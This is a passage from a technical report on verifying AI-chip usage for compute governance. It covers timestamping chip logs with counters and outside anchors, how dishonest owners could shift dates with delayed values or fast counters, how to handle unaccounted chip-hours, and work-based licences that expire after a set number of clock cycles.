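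The calculation uses five quantities:

- b is the time at which an outside value became public.
- a is the time at which an outside party received a later log head.
- E is the time that the chip's counter measured between logging the value and computing that log head.
- x is the time that the counter measured between logging the value and writing the entry in question.
- f is the drift bound.

The chip can't have logged the value before b. If the counter runs fast by at most f, then at least (1 − f)x of real time has passed when it has measured x. The chip therefore wrote the entry no earlier than

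b + (1 − f)x.

The same reasoning works backwards from the anchor. The chip computed the log head no later than a, and the counter measured E − x between the entry and the head. The chip therefore wrote the entry no later than

a − (1 − f)(E − x).

Subtracting the first from the second gives the width of the interval:

(a − b) − (1 − f)E.

Since x cancels out, every entry between the value and the anchor has an interval of the same width.

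Suppose a beacon published a value on 3 July at 08:00, and the outside party received the log head exactly 24 hours later. The chip's counter measured 23 hours and 58 minutes between receiving the value and sending the head. The other two minutes are unaccounted time, spent delivering the value and the head. With a drift bound of 50 parts per million, drift adds 4.3 seconds, so the time of an entry is known to within about 2 minutes 4 seconds. If an entry's counter reading is two hours after the value's, the chip wrote the entry between 10:00:00 and 10:02:04.

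If the chip was also off for three hours that day, the counter measured only 20 hours and 58 minutes. The interval is then 3 hours, 2 minutes and 4 seconds wide, even for entries from long before the outage, because the formula uses only the total, not when the chip was off.

An owner who plans a three-hour shutdown can anchor the log just before it and log a fresh value just after it. The three hours then fall between log entries that can each be dated to within an interval of about two minutes. An owner can't anchor the log just before a sudden power failure.

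The formula relies on the counter not running too fast, but the counter can run slow or stop. Either makes E smaller and the interval wider, so the true time stays inside it. By contrast, a clock that estimates the date from its last comparison with a server gives a narrow but false interval if its counter stops.

The formula also relies on the chip's reported counter being correct. An owner who has extracted the signing key can write any value of E, so for a suspect chip the verifier should use the full interval from b to a, which is 24 hours in the example.

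### Late values, withheld log heads and a month offline

The table shows how an owner can change the interval without making the counter run fast. All cases allow the two minutes for delivery and sending and assume a drift bound of 50 parts per million.

| What happens | Time from value to anchor | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 24 hours | 2 minutes 4 seconds |
| Owner delivers the value six hours late | 24 hours | 6 hours 2 minutes |
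| Owner withholds the log head for six hours | 24 hours | 6 hours 2 minutes |
| Chip offline for 30 days, counter running | 30 days | 4 minutes 10 seconds |
| Chip offline for 30 days and switched off for four of them | 30 days | 4 days 4 minutes |

A late value and a withheld log head have the same effect, and the verifier can't tell them apart from the numbers alone. But a network failure does not widen the interval much if the chip keeps running, because the chip sends its newest log head when the link comes back, and E includes the whole time offline.

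The counter helps honest owners when a chip loses its network link. Suppose a chip logs the anchor value for 09:59 on 29 June, does some work at 10:00, and then has no link until 18:00 on 3 July. Without the counter, the verifier can place the record only somewhere in those four days, and would have to treat it as July work, which needs a permit. With the counter, the verifier can place it within a minute or two on 29 June, so the work needs no permit.

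In the running example, the dishonest owner feeds the chip the same old value on 3 July, does the covered work at 10:00 and anchors the record at 18:00. By then, the chip's counter has measured only eight hours since it received the value. The interval of possible times for the record runs from 09:59 on 29 June to 10:00 on 3 July, and the verifier treats the record as made at the end of that interval.

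A month offline adds little to the possible shift in a record only if the counter is accurate. If the verifier could rely only on an on-die oscillator with an error of 1%, the possible shift would grow by 7.2 hours. With the 5% margin for checking an external pulse against such an oscillator, it would grow by 36 hours.

### A counter that runs 10% fast

The remaining way to get a false date past the formula is to make the counter run faster than the drift bound allows. A counter that runs 10% fast measures 24 hours in 21 hours and 49 minutes. The owner can stop the chip for the other 2 hours and 11 minutes of each day, and the log will show no unaccounted time.

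A fast counter is a realistic threat. Bettinger and colleagues made a protected clock run about 11% fast by delaying a time server's answers. An owner who can make a security chip's clock run 32.5% fast could hide 5.9 hours a day.

The owner has to use up the extra time, because if the chip ran all day with the fast counter, the counter would measure 26.4 hours between a value and an anchor that were 24 hours apart. The width would then be negative, which proves that one of the premises is false. A verifier should check every log for negative widths.

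To backdate work done on 3 July by four days, the owner could deliver the value published on 29 June four days late, do the work, and then keep the chip offline for 40 days. The counter, running 10% fast, would measure 44 days in that time. The owner would anchor the log on 12 August, when the counter would almost exactly match the 44 days since the value was published. The verifier would then wrongly place the work in an interval of a few minutes on 29 June.

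The attack needs 44 days without a fresh value or an anchor. In general, a counter that runs 10% fast can shift a record by at most one eleventh of the time between the value and the anchor:

| Time between value and anchor | Largest hidden shift |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.5 minutes |
| 1 day | 2.2 hours |
| 1 week | 15 hours |
| 44 days | 4 days |

These shifts don't add up from day to day, because each new value and anchor fixes the time again. So if an uncompromised chip exchanges values and receipts every hour, its owner can shift a record by only a few minutes without leaving a visible gap. A larger shift needs a gap, a dishonest outside party or the chip's key.

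The verifier can also protect itself with a larger drift bound, but this widens the intervals on honest owners' records too. With a bound of 10%, the interval for the ordinary day in the first example grows from two minutes to 2 hours and 26 minutes.

### The time of the record and the time of the work

These methods establish when the record was written, but the verifier usually wants to know when the chip did the work. For that, it has to trust the chip to write the record promptly.

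If the firmware writes one record an hour, the work may be up to an hour older than the record. The verifier should move the start of the interval back an hour, so the two-minute interval becomes an hour and two minutes. A long job causes a bigger problem if the chip records it only at the end. A three-day job that ends on 3 July began before the rule took effect, and the single record doesn't show how much of the work the chip did in July. The firmware should write a record when a job starts, at regular intervals while it runs, and when it ends.

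A weight snapshot has a similar limit. The hash shows that certain weights were in the chip's memory when the chip made the record. The owner might have trained them in May on chips that nobody monitored and loaded them onto this chip in July. The snapshot would be correctly dated July, even though the training took place in May. An inspector has to check the transcript of the training run to date the training.

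An owner with the chip's key can write timely records of work that never took place while the chip does something else. Better clocks and more anchors can't expose this, but measurements that don't pass through the chip might. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests putting electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect the meters. High power use while the log shows an idle chip would mean the log is false.

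These measurements are imprecise. According to the report, an owner might pack a workload into fewer chip-hours without changing its power signature, and the same power readings may fit several kinds of work. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

### What unaccounted time could conceal

On an uncompromised chip, unaccounted time is mostly time when the chip was off. These gaps matter because an owner who had found a way to run the chip without its logging firmware would leave the same kind of gap.

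How large a shift matters depends on the rule and the size of the fleet. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so a training run of 10^25 operations takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours. An owner with 100,000 chips would need about 28 hours from each, or 3.9% of a month.

If all 100,000 chips run continuously for a month with clocks that drift by at most 50 parts per million, about 3,600 chip-hours are in doubt, or 0.13% of what the run needs. If the verifier has to allow for counters that run 10% fast, 7.2 million chip-hours are in doubt, enough for two and a half such runs. Daily anchors stop errors in the dates from accumulating, but the hidden hours still add up from day to day. Good clocks may therefore matter more for measuring how much work the chips did than for dating it.

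When time is unaccounted for, a verifier can count it as full use, ask for an explanation, or have the chip stop working.

One way to handle unaccounted time is to count it as full use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Unaccounted time would count as unverified. O'Gara and colleagues propose a similar policy for location checks that measure how quickly a chip answers. If a slow answer can't rule out that the chip is in a forbidden country, the regulator can assume that it is.

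This policy removes the benefit of creating gaps, but it can lead to honest owners being wrongly suspected. Meta's 54-day training run on 16,000 chips had 466 interruptions. If each had cut the power to every chip for ten minutes, the gaps would have totaled 1.2 million chip-hours, less than half of what a run of 10^25 operations needs. The same outages in a fleet of 100,000 chips would leave 7.8 million chip-hours unaccounted for, enough to hide nearly three such runs.

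*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that if the verifier assumes chips work at their theoretical best, honest operators may be unable to account for all the computation they supposedly did. The report suggests assuming the best efficiency operators achieve in practice, and says training commonly reaches about half of the theoretical maximum. Using that figure would halve the number of hidden runs that unaccounted time could represent, but the larger fleet in the example would still be over the limit.

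A gap in a chip's log should have an explanation that can be checked. A power cut affects every chip on the same supply, so their logs should show gaps of about the same length. A single chip that was off for four days while its neighbours kept working should have a repair record. An energy meter that shows a running total is especially useful because it needs no clock. An H100 at full load uses about 700 watts, so three hours of unlogged work would add about 2.1 kilowatt-hours to the total. If the total rose by no more than the logged work explains, the chip was probably off during the gap.

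Paperwork is weaker evidence when the party being checked is a government, which can produce whatever documents it needs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a "missing chips problem", in which a state claims that some chips were lost, for instance in transit, when it has moved them to a secret data centre. All of a missing chip's time is unaccounted for. It is easier to watch a chip while it is off than to find out later what it was doing. In its survey of proposed agreements, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime in which inspectors switch off any hardware whose use they can't verify and keep checking that it stays off.

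The firmware could stop the chip from working when the last outside value in the log is too old. Petrie and Aarne describe this for licences, with the guarantee processor blocking the chip if it has run too long without a new licence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* applies the same idea to firmware updates, which would expire after, for example, three months, or one month at first while the firmware is new and likely to have bugs.

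A rule that limits how long a chip can work without outside values doesn't stop an owner from delivering every value four days late. The dates still advance at the normal rate, so the chip keeps working. The firmware should therefore require a signed receipt for the chip's own recent log head, because nobody can sign for a head before it exists. If the receipt must arrive within a day by the chip's counter, the owner can delay messages by at most a day, unless the counter runs slow or stops.

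An isolated site could receive licences through a data diode, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, but somebody would still have to carry the log head out.

False alarms do the most harm under this rule because honest work stops immediately. If 100,000 chips may run for one day without a receipt and the network fails for three, the owner loses 4.8 million chip-hours. A chip could instead switch to a restricted mode that allows only small jobs, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes this as very hard to build into the first versions.

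A verifier should probably combine the three approaches, for example by excusing a few hours of unaccounted time per chip each month, asking for explanations and meter readings above that, and counting whatever remains unexplained as full use. Automatic stops would then be needed only after weeks without contact. A running counter keeps the dates accurate for that long, so a shorter limit would penalize operators for network failures and add little evidence.

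### Licences that expire after a set amount of work

Dates matter less for rules that limit how much work a chip does. Under a work-based licence, a chip can do a fixed amount of computing and then stops until the regulator issues another licence.

The most detailed design is by Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Each licence is a small signed file that contains a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a licence number. The chip uses it as follows:

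1. When it starts up, or when its allowance runs out, the chip looks for an unused licence in its memory.
2. It checks the regulator's signature and its own identity, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down while it runs. At zero it stops and looks for the next licence.

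Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, that is about 6.4 days of continuous running.

The chip never needs to know the date, so false dates and late messages can't extend a licence. Slowing the chip's clock doesn't help either if the same clock drives the arithmetic, because the chip then does less work. To exceed the allowance, the owner has to interfere with the counting. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. Isolated data centres can use the system too, because the owner can send the regulator a list of its chips and somebody can carry the licences in.

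The chip has to remember which licences it has used, in memory that the owner can't reset. Petrie proposes tiny fuses that the chip can burn only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Any unused allowance is lost when the power goes off, so each restart uses a new licence. If each licence took one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could start at most 100 times. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to send a random number to the regulator at each start and wait for a signed reply. The chip then doesn't need to record old licences, but it does need a connection each time it starts.

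An owner can also stockpile licences. Suppose a regulator gives each of 100,000 chips a licence for 30 days of computing on 1 June, and the owner saves them until the permit rule starts on 1 July. The chips could then perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations without further approval. Petrie proposes that the regulator require signed proof that a chip has used up its previous licence before issuing another. This limits the stock to one licence per chip, so licences should be small. The real-time clock that O'Gara and colleagues want would let licences expire on a set date, but the regulator would then depend on the chip's clock again.

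Anyone who obtains the regulator's private key can issue unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) rate the tamper resistance of the firmware version as low. However, they think it could be ready within a year, much sooner than designs that need new hardware.

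A licence can't show when the chip did the work or what the work was. A million cycles of climate modelling use up as much allowance as a million cycles of AI training. A licence also doesn't show how much work the chip did, because a power cut may have wiped out part of the allowance, so the total of all licences issued is only an upper limit on the work done.

The regulator can still get rough dates from the licences. Nobody can use a licence before the regulator signs it, so the work must have happened after the licence was issued. It must also have happened before the chip's signed proof that the licence was used up. If seven days pass between the two and the licence allows 6.4 days of running, about 14 hours are unaccounted for. That figure is approximate because AI chips change their clock speed with load and temperature.

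Work-based licences therefore suit a rule that limits total operations regardless of date, such as "no more than 10^26 operations without approval". They can't show whether the covered work in the running example took place on 29 June or 3 July. To establish that, the regulator needs a dated log, or it has to collect and cancel all unused allowance before the rule takes effect.
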